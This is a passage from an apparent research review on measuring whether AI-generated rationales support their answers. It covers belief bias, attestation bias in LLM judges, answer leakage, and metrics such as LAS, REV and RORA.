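A simple model with invented numbers gives an idea. Let s be the share of rationales that are sufficient. Raters accept all of these, and they also accept a share g of the insufficient ones. As before, t and f are the shares of sufficient and insufficient rationales that the entailment model accepts. Then

human support rating = s + (1 − s)g

support rate = st + (1 − s)f

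gap = s(1 − t) + (1 − s)(g − f)

The term s(1 − t) comes from sufficient rationales that the entailment model misses, which can happen with any question. The term (1 − s)(g − f) comes from insufficient rationales that raters accept more often than the model does, and it grows with g. The table assumes that half of the rationales are sufficient and that t is 0.85.

| | Hard to guess (g = 0.05, f = 0.05) | Guessable for raters (g = 0.6, f = 0.05) | Guessable for raters and model (g = 0.6, f = 0.5) |
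|---|---|---|---|
| Human support rating | 52.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Support rate | 45% | 45% | 67.5% |
| Gap | 7.5 points | 35 points | 12.5 points |
| Entailment model's verdicts that are correct | 90% | 90% | 67.5% |

In the last column, the entailment model has also learned many of the answers and accepts half of the insufficient rationales. The gap shrinks from 35 points to 12.5, but only because the model now makes the same kind of mistake as the raters. Agreement on individual rationales can improve for the same reason, rising from 65% to 87.5% if the raters accept every insufficient rationale that the model accepts. An evaluator who chose the entailment model that agreed best with these raters would choose this one, even though it is worse at detecting insufficient rationales.

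Correcting the support rate for classifier error would not help if the evaluator estimated t and f from the same raters' labels. The evaluator would then be assuming that the raters' verdicts are correct, so the corrected rate would be 80%, the same as theirs.

To test this explanation, researchers could have people and an entailment model judge the same rationales, then compare the gap on questions with high and low question-only baselines. No study seems to have reported this comparison, so the mechanism is inferred from separate evidence about people and about models. The results could also be hard to interpret, because s and t may differ between the two groups of questions. For example, rationales for everyday questions may leave out more common knowledge, which would widen the gap even if raters never guessed.

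### Belief bias in people

Psychologists have for decades studied a similar error called belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. The standard experiments are in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983). Students read passages of about 80 words and judged whether a conclusion followed from them. One passage stated that no highly trained dogs are vicious and that some police dogs are vicious, and students judged whether it follows that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs.

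That conclusion is true in real life but does not follow from the passage, because every highly trained dog could still be a police dog. The passage does imply that some police dogs are not highly trained, which people find much harder to believe. By reversing the terms this way, the researchers could pair believable and unbelievable conclusions with both valid and invalid arguments. The table shows how often participants accepted each combination.

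| Conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Follows, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Does not follow, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Does not follow, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

An insufficient rationale for a guessable question most resembles the third row. In the first experiment, participants accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed from the premises. In the second, one group saw only the premises, without the surrounding passage, and showed a similar bias towards believable conclusions, so the extra text was not the cause. In the third, participants were told to say yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed from the passage, but they still accepted two-thirds of the believable conclusions that did not follow.

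Participants also explained their decisions aloud. In the first experiment, 22 of the 24 accepted the believable conclusion that did not follow. Only six of those 22 mentioned both premises, and 14 mentioned irrelevant information from the passage or from outside it. Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion without checking it if they agree with it, or may check it, find that the premises don't contradict it, and fall back on what they believe. Similarly, a rater could accept "Fred" without looking for a name in the rationale, or after noticing only that nothing in it conflicts with "Fred".

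Later experiments confirm the bias but differ on how far instructions can reduce it. *Debiasing by instruction* found that it persisted when the instructions stressed logical necessity, in contrast to an earlier experiment. In *Is clinical, musculoskeletal pain associated with poorer logical reasoning?*, which used a short version of the task, participants were correct 99% of the time when belief agreed with logic and 55% when it did not. The corresponding figures in the third experiment of 1983 were 97% and 43%.

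The difference between 67% and 6% in that experiment probably overstates how much belief would inflate a human support rating, because it reflects people's rejection of unbelievable conclusions as well as their extra acceptance of believable ones. Only the extra acceptance makes g larger. *Necessity, possibility and belief* found both effects when it compared believable and unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones, and the tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions was marked.

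Belief may also have little effect on how well people tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, reanalysed 22 studies with 993 participants using signal detection theory, which assumes that people accept an argument when it seems stronger than some cutoff. Belief could make valid and invalid arguments harder to tell apart, or it could just lower the cutoff. Overall, participants distinguished valid from invalid arguments about equally well whether or not the conclusions were believable, which suggests that belief mainly moves the cutoff. The effect varied with reasoning ability.

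Suppose a rater accepts 84% of sufficient rationales and 50% of insufficient ones (invented figures). If apparent strength is normally distributed, lowering the cutoff by one standard deviation raises these rates to 98% and 84%. The gap shrinks from 34 points to 14, although the rater can distinguish the two kinds of rationale as well as before. If belief lowers raters' cutoffs in this way, a high g does not mean that they cannot see what is missing, and a finer scale than yes or no might show that they can.

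Belief may influence raters more than it influenced the students in these experiments. The students had an exact rule, that the conclusion must necessarily follow, while raters often have to decide for themselves what "support" means.

### Entailment without reading the premise

Classifiers can take a different kind of shortcut by learning the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses instead of learning to compare the hypotheses with the premises. For example, writers tend to use negative words when they need a contradiction. A *hypothesis-only baseline* is the accuracy of a classifier that sees the hypothesis but no premise, and is the entailment counterpart of a question-only baseline. If the hypotheses carried no clues to the label, such a classifier could do no better than chance.

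Hypotheses written by language models have the same problem. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) had three models recreate part of a standard entailment dataset. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses reached 86–96% accuracy, where chance is about a third. These figures show how well a classifier could do without the premise, but one given the premise may still use it. The paper cites earlier work that found this in practice, and the shuffled-rationale test suggested the same about the classifier that Eisenstein and colleagues used.

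General language models are also prone to attestation bias, because their training data covers many of the people and events in the hypotheses. "Google owns YouTube" doesn't entail "Google bought YouTube", since Google might have built it, but a model trained on text about the purchase may predict entailment anyway. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the bias in three models in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*.

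They first asked each model whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown, with no premise. A hypothesis that the model called true counted as attested. They then replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one but kept the names. For example, the premise for "George Bush is a politician from Texas" changed from "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" to "George Bush resided in Texas". The new premises hardly ever entail the hypothesis, so nearly every prediction of entailment is a mistake. (A manual check found that about 10% of the new pairs were accidental entailments.)

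| Model | Increase in wrong entailment predictions if attested | Score when memory agrees with the correct label | Score when memory disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 1.9 times | 65.5 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.2 times | 85.0 | 10.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 2.0 times | 79.1 | 31.5 |

The scores are for the original premises, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. GPT-3.5 appeared to be very good at entailment when the correct label matched what it had memorized, but was close to chance when the label did not match. The size of the drop depends on the dataset. On an older, more varied one, PaLM's score fell only from 87.1 to 83.4.

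Random premises about the same person stay on the subject, so they are a harder test than shuffled rationales.

The bias can also make a model miss real entailments, so it affects t as well as f. GPT-3.5 recognised 92% of entailments with the original names, 76% with placeholders such as "location X", and 55% with randomly chosen well-known names. The replacements left the logic unchanged but removed any help from memory. McKenna and colleagues also found that telling the models to ignore what they remembered made little difference. The support rate for a system that answers questions about celebrities could therefore be higher than for an equally good system that answers questions about private documents.

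### Do newer models still do this?

Attestation bias persisted in the next generation of models. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3 70B also did very badly when the correct label went against its memory. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, found the bias in Llama 3, Mistral and a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the bias but did not remove it. They also tried to reduce it by training models on made-up inferences that the models could not judge from memory.

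On short formal arguments, the strongest models now show very little belief bias. Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, gave 14 models 160 arguments like those in the 1983 experiments. Twelve models were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted. The average difference was 10.8 points, but it was under 2 points for the strongest models and up to 46.9 for the weakest.

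The large differences are hard to interpret. Half of the arguments used nonsense words such as "blargs", and Poddar and colleagues grouped these with the unbelievable ones. By their counts, a model that always answered "invalid" would be right on 64 of the 82 arguments where logic and belief agree, but on only 20 of the 78 where they conflict, a difference of 52 percentage points without any influence from belief. Some weak models may have answered "invalid" too often. The results for the strongest models are more reliable, because a model that is nearly always right cannot have a large bias of either kind.

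A model that does well on syllogisms may still rely on its own knowledge when it judges a real answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested models that grade answers against a supplied reference answer. When the researchers replaced the reference with one that conflicted with a judge's own knowledge, the judge often failed to follow it. When the replacement agreed with the judge's knowledge, grading was almost as accurate as with the original. The judges could evidently follow the procedure, but they gave their own knowledge priority over the text.

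*Task Matters* (2025) describes the same behaviour in GPT-4o, which gave no credit to an answer that matched the supplied text but was false in reality. GPT-5.2 showed the steepest decline of the models tested when text and knowledge conflicted, and the paper suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. That worry is reasonable, though the decline does not directly measure how GPT-5.2 grades answers.

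These studies mostly concern judges that reject what a text supports. The Fran example is closer to a different error, in which a judge accepts a poor rationale because the answer is right. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) calls flawed reasoning with a correct answer the most critical case for model judges. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested ten models on this case, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model wrote a flawed rationale for either a right or a wrong answer, then judged it in a separate prompt.

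The models' verdicts matched the intended flaw with a score of 0.58 for right answers and 0.79 for wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each verdict had two options, the models missed about 21% of the flawed rationales for right answers and about 10% for wrong ones. Attestation bias would produce this pattern, but there are other possible explanations. A wrong answer is itself a clue that the rationale is flawed. Models may also be poor at writing bad arguments for true answers, in which case some of the "flawed" rationales may have been sound. Mancoridis and Hitzig measured the models' self-consistency and did not have people check the rationales.

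A rationale can also influence a model judge just by sounding right. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested models that judge answers to questions about images. With the image, question and answer unchanged, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the verdicts about as much on average as deliberate persuasion did. The paper uses signal detection theory to distinguish a lower cutoff for accepting an answer from a reduced ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as Trippas and colleagues did for people.

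An evaluator could record a model's predictions before showing it the rationale, to find out how much of f comes from answers the model can give without it. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) takes a similar approach to fact-checking. It sorts claims by whether the model is confident and whether it is correct before seeing any evidence, then examines how the evidence changes its verdict.

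### When the evidence already contains the answer

A judge can also bypass the rationale by finding the answer in the source passages. *What Do Rationales Communicate?* examined this with 400 questions from three datasets (MuSiQue, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA) that require combining facts from several passages. One DeepSeek model wrote an answer and a rationale. The same model then acted as a verifier, using the evidence and the answer to decide whether the answer was supported.

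The evidence and the answer stayed the same while the rationale varied. The verifier received no rationale, the original, a harmless paraphrase, or one of two corrupted versions. One corruption replaced an important name, date or place, and the other made the rationale point to a different answer. The table shows how often the verifier returned "supported".

| Rationale | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
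|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 97% | 93% |
| Original | 85.5% | 100% | 93% |
| Paraphrased | 84.5% | 99% | 93% |
| Wrong name, date or place | 46.5% | 66% | 42% |
| Points to another answer | 45% | 65% | 48% |

The verifier accepted almost as many answers without a rationale as with the original one, so a high support rate in this set-up is weak evidence that the rationales are good. Individual verdicts changed more than the overall rates did. On MuSiQue, adding the original rationale changed 14% of verdicts, compared with 3% when the same test was repeated, but changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

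Corrupted rationales lowered the support rate, partly because the prompt included an instruction to check the rationale against the evidence. When the prompt required only a judgement of whether the answer was supported, the corruptions changed 10–22% of verdicts instead of 34–55%. A verifier judging only the answer can reasonably ignore a bad rationale if the evidence is clear.

The difference was clear when the verifier assessed the answer and the rationale separately. On HotpotQA, it judged whether the source passages supported the answer, whether the rationale was faithful to those passages, and whether the whole output was supported. When the rationale contained a wrong name, date or place, the verifier rated 90% of the answers as supported but only 12% of the rationales as faithful. It also rated 12% of the whole outputs as supported, compared with 66% when it gave only a single verdict.

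The researchers also compared some of the verdicts with human judgement. An annotator saw the question, evidence, answer and rationale, but not the verdict. The annotator called nine of ten corrupted rationales that the verifier accepted unsupported or unclear, and rejected 19 of 20 that the verifier rejected. In one accepted case, the corruption moved the headquarters of Universal Music Group from Santa Monica to New York, but the verifier could still find the answer in the evidence. Ten cases are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the researchers picked them to study such failures.

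Here the model was too lenient and the person was strict, the reverse of the Fran example. The type of flaw probably explains much of this reversal. A corrupted rationale contains a false statement that conflicts with the visible evidence, while the Fran rationale makes only true statements but leaves out a name. Readers in the experiment by Park and colleagues also noticed contradictions much more often than missing steps.

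The study doesn't test guessing, because the answer comes from supplied evidence instead of memory. But in both cases the judge can accept the answer without relying on the rationale. On MuSiQue, the corruptions had more effect when the answer was harder to work out. Replacing a name, date or place changed 37.5% of verdicts on two-step questions and 48.5% on four-step questions. This is consistent with the verifier relying more on the rationale when it cannot easily find the answer itself, though only 33 of the questions needed four steps.

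The mistakes also occur without deliberate corruption. In a sample of 100 original outputs, 11 had rationales that misstated the evidence. The same deliberate corruptions changed 75–77% of verdicts when the verifier was a Qwen model, 28% when it was Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2–8% when it was DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 may have checked each answer directly against the evidence. That would make it hard to mislead, but its verdicts would contain almost no information about the rationale.

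### Are the raters making a mistake?

Good explanations leave out what readers already know. If someone asks whether a goldfish could live in the Dead Sea, a sensible reply is "No, the Dead Sea is almost ten times as salty as the ocean." A strict entailment model should reject this reply because it does not state that goldfish are freshwater fish or that such fish die in very salty water. Most readers know both facts, and stating them would make the reply longer but no more convincing. On this view, raters who accept the reply are applying a reasonable standard, and strict entailment is too strict.

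The figures in the earlier illustration fit this view equally well. Half of the rationales there were insufficient, and raters accepted 60% of those, or 30 of every 100 rationales. If those 30 omit only what every reader knows, then 80 of the 100 are sufficient by the looser standard, the raters have made no mistakes, and the support rate of 45% is much too low. A 35-point gap could therefore mean that raters are too lenient, that the entailment model is too strict, or both.

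To decide between these, an evaluator has to look at what the rationale leaves out. Background knowledge may fill a gap, as in the usual definition of entailment, but not if it establishes the answer by itself. For example, an evaluator may supply the fact that goldfish are freshwater fish, since this leaves open whether the Dead Sea is too salty for them. The fact that Fran's son is Fred can't be supplied in the same way, because it is enough to establish the answer without the rationale.

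The belief-bias experiments limit this defence. In the example about police dogs, the only ordinary shared knowledge that could connect the passage to the conclusion is the conclusion itself. Most participants also accepted the believable conclusions even though the instructions ruled out outside knowledge. But people are rarely asked to set aside what they know. Trippas and colleagues note that relying on prior belief is thought to be useful in many situations, although it is a handicap in assessing the form of an argument. Someone who wants to know whether goldfish can live in the Dead Sea should use everything they know, but a rater has the narrower job of judging what the rationale contributes.

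The right standard also depends on who will use the rationale. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) examines whether quotations from medical guidelines support the claims that language models attach to them. It uses a model judge that is instructed not to rely on outside knowledge. The judge may use the question to identify which patient or condition a claim is about, but never as evidence, and must choose the less favourable verdict when it cannot decide between two. These rules suit readers who need to check medical advice and may not be able to fill a gap safely. They would also reject the reply about the goldfish, even though almost any reader could fill the gap in it.

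## How can a test isolate what the rationale adds?

The most direct method is to have an observer, either a person or a model, predict the answer twice, first from the question alone and then with the rationale as well. Researchers call the improvement *simulatability*:

simulatability = accuracy with question and rationale − accuracy with question alone

Simulatability is an observer's accuracy at predicting answers with the rationales minus the question-only baseline. If the observer predicts 60 of 100 answers from the questions alone and 75 with the rationales, simulatability is 0.15.

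Accuracy here usually means agreement with the model's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, Wiegreffe and colleagues instead measured agreement with the correct answer. The two measures differ when the model is wrong, because a good argument for a wrong answer helps an observer predict the model but leads them away from the correct answer. In their results on one set of commonsense questions, human-written rationales raised the observer's accuracy by 19 points, while rationales from a model that also chose the answers lowered it by 6. The model's own answer is the better target for testing whether a rationale supports the answer given with it.

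### Guessable questions leave little room

If an observer can already predict 95% of the answers from the questions, even perfect rationales can add only 5 points. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalized gain = (accuracy with rationale − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 95% to 98% and a rise from 50% to 80% both have a normalized gain of 0.6, although the raw gains are 3 and 30 points. But chance affects the normalized gain much more when the baseline is high. With 100 questions, one extra correct prediction changes it by 0.02 at a baseline of 50% but by 0.20 at a baseline of 95%.

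Normalizing does not correct for answer leakage. An observer who reads "The answer is Fred" will predict "Fred" almost every time, so a system that wrote only sentences like this would have a normalized gain close to 1.

### Adjusting for leakage

Hase and colleagues tried to correct for leakage by sorting the rationales into those that leak (the observer can predict the model's answer from the rationale alone) and those that do not. They then average the gain within each group and give the two groups equal weight:

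leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) = (average gain for leaking rationales + average gain for the others) / 2

Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales leak (all these numbers are invented).

| | 80 leaking | 20 not leaking | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the question alone | 52 | 12 | 64 |
| Correct from the question and rationale | 80 | 11 | 91 |
| Average gain | 0.35 | −0.05 | 0.27 |

The plain average is 0.27, but the leakage-adjusted score is (0.35 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.15. The adjustment stops the larger group from dominating, but leaking rationales still have half the weight. If all 80 leaking rationales only restated the answer, the system would still score 0.15, even though its other rationales had a slightly negative effect on average.

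Equal weighting also makes the score depend heavily on a few rationales. Here each non-leaking rationale counts four times as much as a leaking one. The non-leaking rationales are unlikely to be typical, because they are only those from which the observer picked a wrong answer, and some of them will be misleading.

Still, the adjustment can change which system looks best. Hase and colleagues used T5, a small language model, as the observer and tested several ways of generating explanations for commonsense questions.

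| Source of explanations | Observer's accuracy | LAS (in points) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A system that explained every option and then chose one | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model that chose an answer and then explained it | 92.3% | −1.3 |

The last model's explanations allowed the most accurate predictions, yet their adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero.

To check the automatic scores, three of the researchers took the observer's role for 600 examples. They agreed with T5 78% of the time about whether an explanation leaked, and 59% of the time about whether it helped, hurt or made no difference. The rank correlation for the second judgement was 0.29. T5 is therefore a rough substitute for a human observer on individual examples, though averages over many examples may be more reliable.

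The scores did not match crowd workers' ratings of quality. The best predictor of a high rating was whether T5 could get the answer from the explanation alone. The effect was small, at 0.14 points on a five-point scale for the commonsense questions and 0.19 for a set of entailment problems. Raters may reward leakage, or good explanations may just usually reveal their conclusions.

### Comparing with an empty restatement

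Another approach is to compare the rationale with a sentence that contains the answer but gives no reason for it. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, combine the question and the answer into a statement such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model to predict the answer from this restatement, and another to predict it from the restatement and the rationale together. The score for a rationale is

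REV = log P(answer given rationale and restatement) − log P(answer given restatement)

Suppose the restatement alone gives the answer a probability of 0.5. A rationale that raises this probability to 0.9 scores 0.59, one that leaves it unchanged scores 0, and one that lowers it to 0.25 scores −0.69 (using natural logarithms). Because the score uses probabilities, it can detect a rationale that makes the observer more confident without changing the prediction.

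Chen and colleagues compared REV with crowd workers' ratings on 230 questions from ECQA. The workers judged whether each rationale justified the answer and, if it did, how much information it added. Their ratings put four sources of rationales in the same order as REV did, while LAS and the correct-answer version of simulatability reversed the bottom two. This is weak evidence for REV, since its scores for those two sources were very close (0.58 and 0.56).

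They also applied REV to 250 rationales that GPT-3 had written for correct answers. A positive score matched the human judgement of support 80% of the time. A rule that accepted every rationale might agree with people almost as often, because in the ratings of GPT-3's explanations described earlier, people judged the new information relevant about 65–85% of the time.

A high REV score does not mean that the answer is correct. Chains of thought from GPT-3 and LaMDA had similar average scores (0.92 and 0.99), although GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA 59%. Leaving out correctness is appropriate for a measure of support, but Chen and colleagues note that REV also does not measure whether the rationale is true.

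### Ignoring the leaked words

REV works badly on yes/no questions. If the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the restatement "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already reveals that the answer is yes, which leaves the rationale almost nothing to add. *RORA* describes a measure that instead trains the observer to disregard leaked answers. It takes four steps:

1. Train a very simple model to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and find the words it relies on most. A simple model cannot follow an argument, so these words are probably leaks.
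2. Rewrite those words to fit each possible answer, so that the leaked answer is no longer a reliable clue.
3. Train an observer on all the versions, with a penalty if it relies on clues that work in some versions but not in others.
4. Subtract the log probability that a question-only model gives the answer from the log probability that this observer gives it.

Deleting the suspicious words would be simpler, but the gaps can be clues too. In English, for example, a word missing between an auxiliary and the main verb may well be "not".

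The researchers tested the measure on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts. They compared human-written lists of relevant facts with rationales deliberately designed to leak the answer. The measures use different scales, so the scores are comparable only within a column.

| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS | Simulatability (correct answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
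| Relevant facts and "The answer is True" | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Restatement of question and answer | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| "The answer is True" | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA scored the facts well above the empty rationales and gave nearly the same score when the answer was added to them. REV scored the bare answer higher than the facts. LAS was undefined when every rationale leaked the answer, because its second group was then empty. On ECQA, whose questions have varied answers, REV also ranked the four kinds of rationale sensibly, but it scored a rationale that merely repeated the question at 0.436, its highest score in the paper.

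RORA's scores also matched human ratings more closely than REV's did. Crowd workers rated rationales from four language models for 229 StrategyQA questions, and their individual ratings correlated at 0.36 with RORA's scores and 0.05 with REV's. Even 0.36 is too low to show whether a particular rationale is good. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but so did ordinary simulatability, probably because the models ranged from GPT-4 to the much weaker Flan-T5.

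The measure has to be tuned, because empty restatements score well if the search for leaks is too cautious, and all scores fall towards zero if the penalty is too strong. An evaluator should therefore include some deliberately empty rationales to check the settings.

### Knowledge and leakage in human-written rationales

RORA is designed to separate reasons from leaked answers automatically. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, did this by hand for two sets of human-written rationales, CoS-E and ECQA. For 120 questions, crowd workers found useful background knowledge in 86% of the ECQA rationales and 30% of the CoS-E ones. They also said that 83% of the ECQA rationales and 43% of the CoS-E ones leaked the answer. In a separate test on 100 questions, people who saw only the rationale and the options picked the correct answer 78% of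 the time for ECQA and 43% for CoS-E.

One of the researchers then sorted all 1,221 rationales in a CoS-E evaluation set by whether they contained background knowledge and whether they leaked. The last column shows how often a T5 model trained on CoS-E rationales chose the correct answer from the question and rationale.

| Rationale contains | Share | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge without a leak | 4.8% | 71.2% |
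| Knowledge and a leak | 6.7% | 97.6% |
| A leak without knowledge | 44.8% | 96.3% |
| Neither | 43.7% | 58.0% |

A version of the model trained without rationales answered 57.0% of all the questions correctly when it saw only the question. Accuracy rose to 96% with rationales that leaked the answer without adding knowledge, such as "discount shop retail shop" for a question about where to find a cheap book. Adding knowledge to a leak made almost no difference. Knowledge without a leak seems to have helped too, but this group contains only 59 questions.

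Sun and colleagues report a larger benefit for that group, a 47% improvement in accuracy, from 40.7% to 59.9%, after training with only 5% of the rationales. The comparison is misleading because the 40.7% comes from a model that had never trained with rationales but received them in the test. The unfamiliar text evidently lowered the model's accuracy, which fell from 57.0% to 46.1% on the whole set when rationales were present. Compared with 57.0%, the gain is only about 3 points.

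A rationale can also leak the answer less visibly, through the order of its sentences. ECQA rationales discuss the correct option before the wrong ones, so a model can learn to pick whichever option the rationale discusses first. Masking the answer's name would not remove this clue. After training on a few rationales in their original order, a model scored 93.9% on test rationales in the same order but 76.7% when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

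### How much should the observer know?

The result of a before-and-after test depends on what the observer already knows. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three requirements for measures of how well a rationale predicts the answer:

- The model's bare answer, used as the rationale, should get the highest score, because nothing predicts the answer better.
- The score should change when the rationale's meaning changes, but not when only its wording does.
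- The score of the bare answer should not depend on how accurate the model is.

None of the existing types of measure they tested met all three. On a set of entailment problems, a measure similar to that of Hase and colleagues gave the bare answer a gain of only 9 points. Its scores also differed by 33 points between questions the model got right and questions it got wrong. The likely cause is the observer's earlier training on large amounts of text. When the model was right, the observer could usually predict the answer from the question, so the rationale added little.

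Chan and colleagues then used an observer without that earlier training. With this observer, the bare answer gained 55 points and the gap shrank to 2. It did best on the first and third requirements. But on two sets of commonsense questions, it was much less sensitive to changes in meaning than an observer that had the earlier training and had learned to predict the correct answers.

A similar test with five people and 50 commonsense questions replaced every letter with the next one in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". Participants could match patterns but could not easily use what they knew. The average gain from the bare answer rose from 52 to 72 points.

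These results show how much an observer's knowledge can hide, but the first requirement makes FRAME unsuitable for testing measures of justification. A measure that gives "Fred" the highest possible score as a rationale for "Fred" rewards leakage of the answer, which REV and RORA are designed to avoid. An observer who cannot understand the text also cannot tell a reason from a coincidence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the bare answer reveals very little about anyone's reasoning, and they recommend moving beyond such measures.

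Modern language models are far more capable observers, which makes the problem worse. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models learn from explained examples and then predict how a text classifier would label new texts. The classifier was wrong on half of the test texts, so an observer that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. On several datasets, observers given only a task description and the label names scored above 0.7, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any explanation. Adding explanations changed few predictions.

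Hiding the label names caused a different problem, because observers then had to work out what "Class_0" and "Class_1" meant. So an explanation that only named the class, such as "surgeon", outperformed every real explanation of the same type. Poché and colleagues recommend always including such a leaking explanation for comparison, testing several observers, and using extra cases that the model got wrong. The extra cases matter because an observer who solves the task alone will look like a good predictor whenever the model is right.

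A less capable observer can also reveal missing steps. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a coherent chain of thought may omit critical reasoning that only strong models can supply.

### Asking people before and after

In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) had people answer each question before and after reading a rationale. They chose StrategyQA and a set of science questions (OBQA) because people already do well on easier commonsense questions. Three language models wrote the rationales, and each answer was decided by a majority of five participants.

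| Participants' answer | Joshi and colleagues' label | StrategyQA | OBQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before, right after | Useful | 17.8% | 15.3% |
| Wrong after | Not useful | 35.0% | 54.9% |
| Right before and after | Unsure | 47.2% | 29.9% |

The last row is uninformative because the participants would probably have given the same answer without reading anything. The rationale might have given them a better reason for that answer, but their answers do not show this. Counting these cases as successes would raise the apparent success rate on StrategyQA from 18% to 65%.

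The other two labels also need care. "Not useful" combines rationales that failed to correct a mistake with rationales that caused one, which is worse. On a yes/no question, anyone who was wrong and changes their mind will be right, even if the rationale only made them doubt their first answer. Giving some participants an irrelevant rationale would show how often this happens.

Useful rationales can also be false. One published example helped people conclude that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, but it places the start of that movement in the late 1600s instead of the early twentieth century. Usefulness also does not measure how well a rationale supports the model's answer, since a rationale that strongly supports a wrong answer will tend to lead people to that answer too. Joshi and colleagues found that such support was not an important predictor of a rationale's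 usefulness.

### Asking a different question

Joshi and colleagues also used the idea that an observer who has only copied an answer should do badly on a related question with a different answer. One rationale explains that the Moscow Kremlin would fit inside Disneyland because the Kremlin covers 68 acres and Disneyland covers 85. The related question is whether the Kremlin is bigger than Disneyland. The answer is no, which an observer can work out by comparing the areas but not by remembering the earlier "yes". Rationales that had been useful for the original questions also helped people with new ones, and the others sometimes misled them.

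Mayne and colleagues applied the method to 18 recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. In one task, a model predicts whether a patient has heart disease and explains its prediction, and an observer then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient. The observer sees the model's first answer with or without the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats the answer gives no advantage. Explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 4 to 11 points, depending on the model, a normalized gain of 11–37%. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses the same two-stage procedure. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) instructs participants to predict the model's answer instead of giving their own.

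This method avoids the simplest kind of leakage, but it tests something slightly different from justification, because a rationale can fully justify one answer without indicating how the model would answer in another case.

### Does one model's reasoning help another?

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* that a chain of thought from one model often leads other models to the same answer. These models may have followed the reasoning, but they may also have copied the answer or been able to produce it without the chain of thought.

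Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, separated these possibilities by dividing each chain of thought from a stronger model into ten parts and giving weaker models the first part, then the first two, and so on. In one version the weaker model had to answer immediately, and in the other it could continue the reasoning first. With the complete chains, the weaker models came within 4 percentage points of the stronger ones on average on all three sets of problems, although one weaker model could solve only 16% of the competition mathematics problems by itself.

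When the weaker models had to answer immediately, the reason they succeeded depended on the task. On competition mathematics, 94.5% of first correct answers came after the chain had stated the answer, so the models were mostly copying. On multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, 64.4% came before the chain stated the answer. The weaker models differed in accuracy even before they saw any of the chain, which suggests that much of this success came from their own knowledge. On logic puzzles with many blanks to fill in, the chain had supplied an average of 83% of the blanks by the time a model first got the whole puzzle right.

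The weaker models did much better on mathematics when they could continue the reasoning. In that version, 88% of first correct answers came before the chain stated the answer. Cheng and colleagues then set aside the problems that the weaker model could solve without help. In 494 of the remaining cases, part of the chain was enough even though it did not contain the answer. About half of these partial chains gave a general approach, and about half gave intermediate results. This is good evidence that reasoning can help another model without revealing the answer, although some successes may be luck, since a model had several chances at each problem.

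### Controls for a new study

A study of human support ratings and entailment-based support rates can use the same logic. Both people and entailment models should assess several versions of each item. For example, the complete rationale might be "Fran is the mother of Scrooge's nephew [Fred]."

| Control | In the Fran example | Error it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| No rationale | The question and the answer "Fred" | Accepting an answer because it seems true |
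| Rationale from another question | A sentence about Ravel, with the answer "Fred" | Accepting almost any text |
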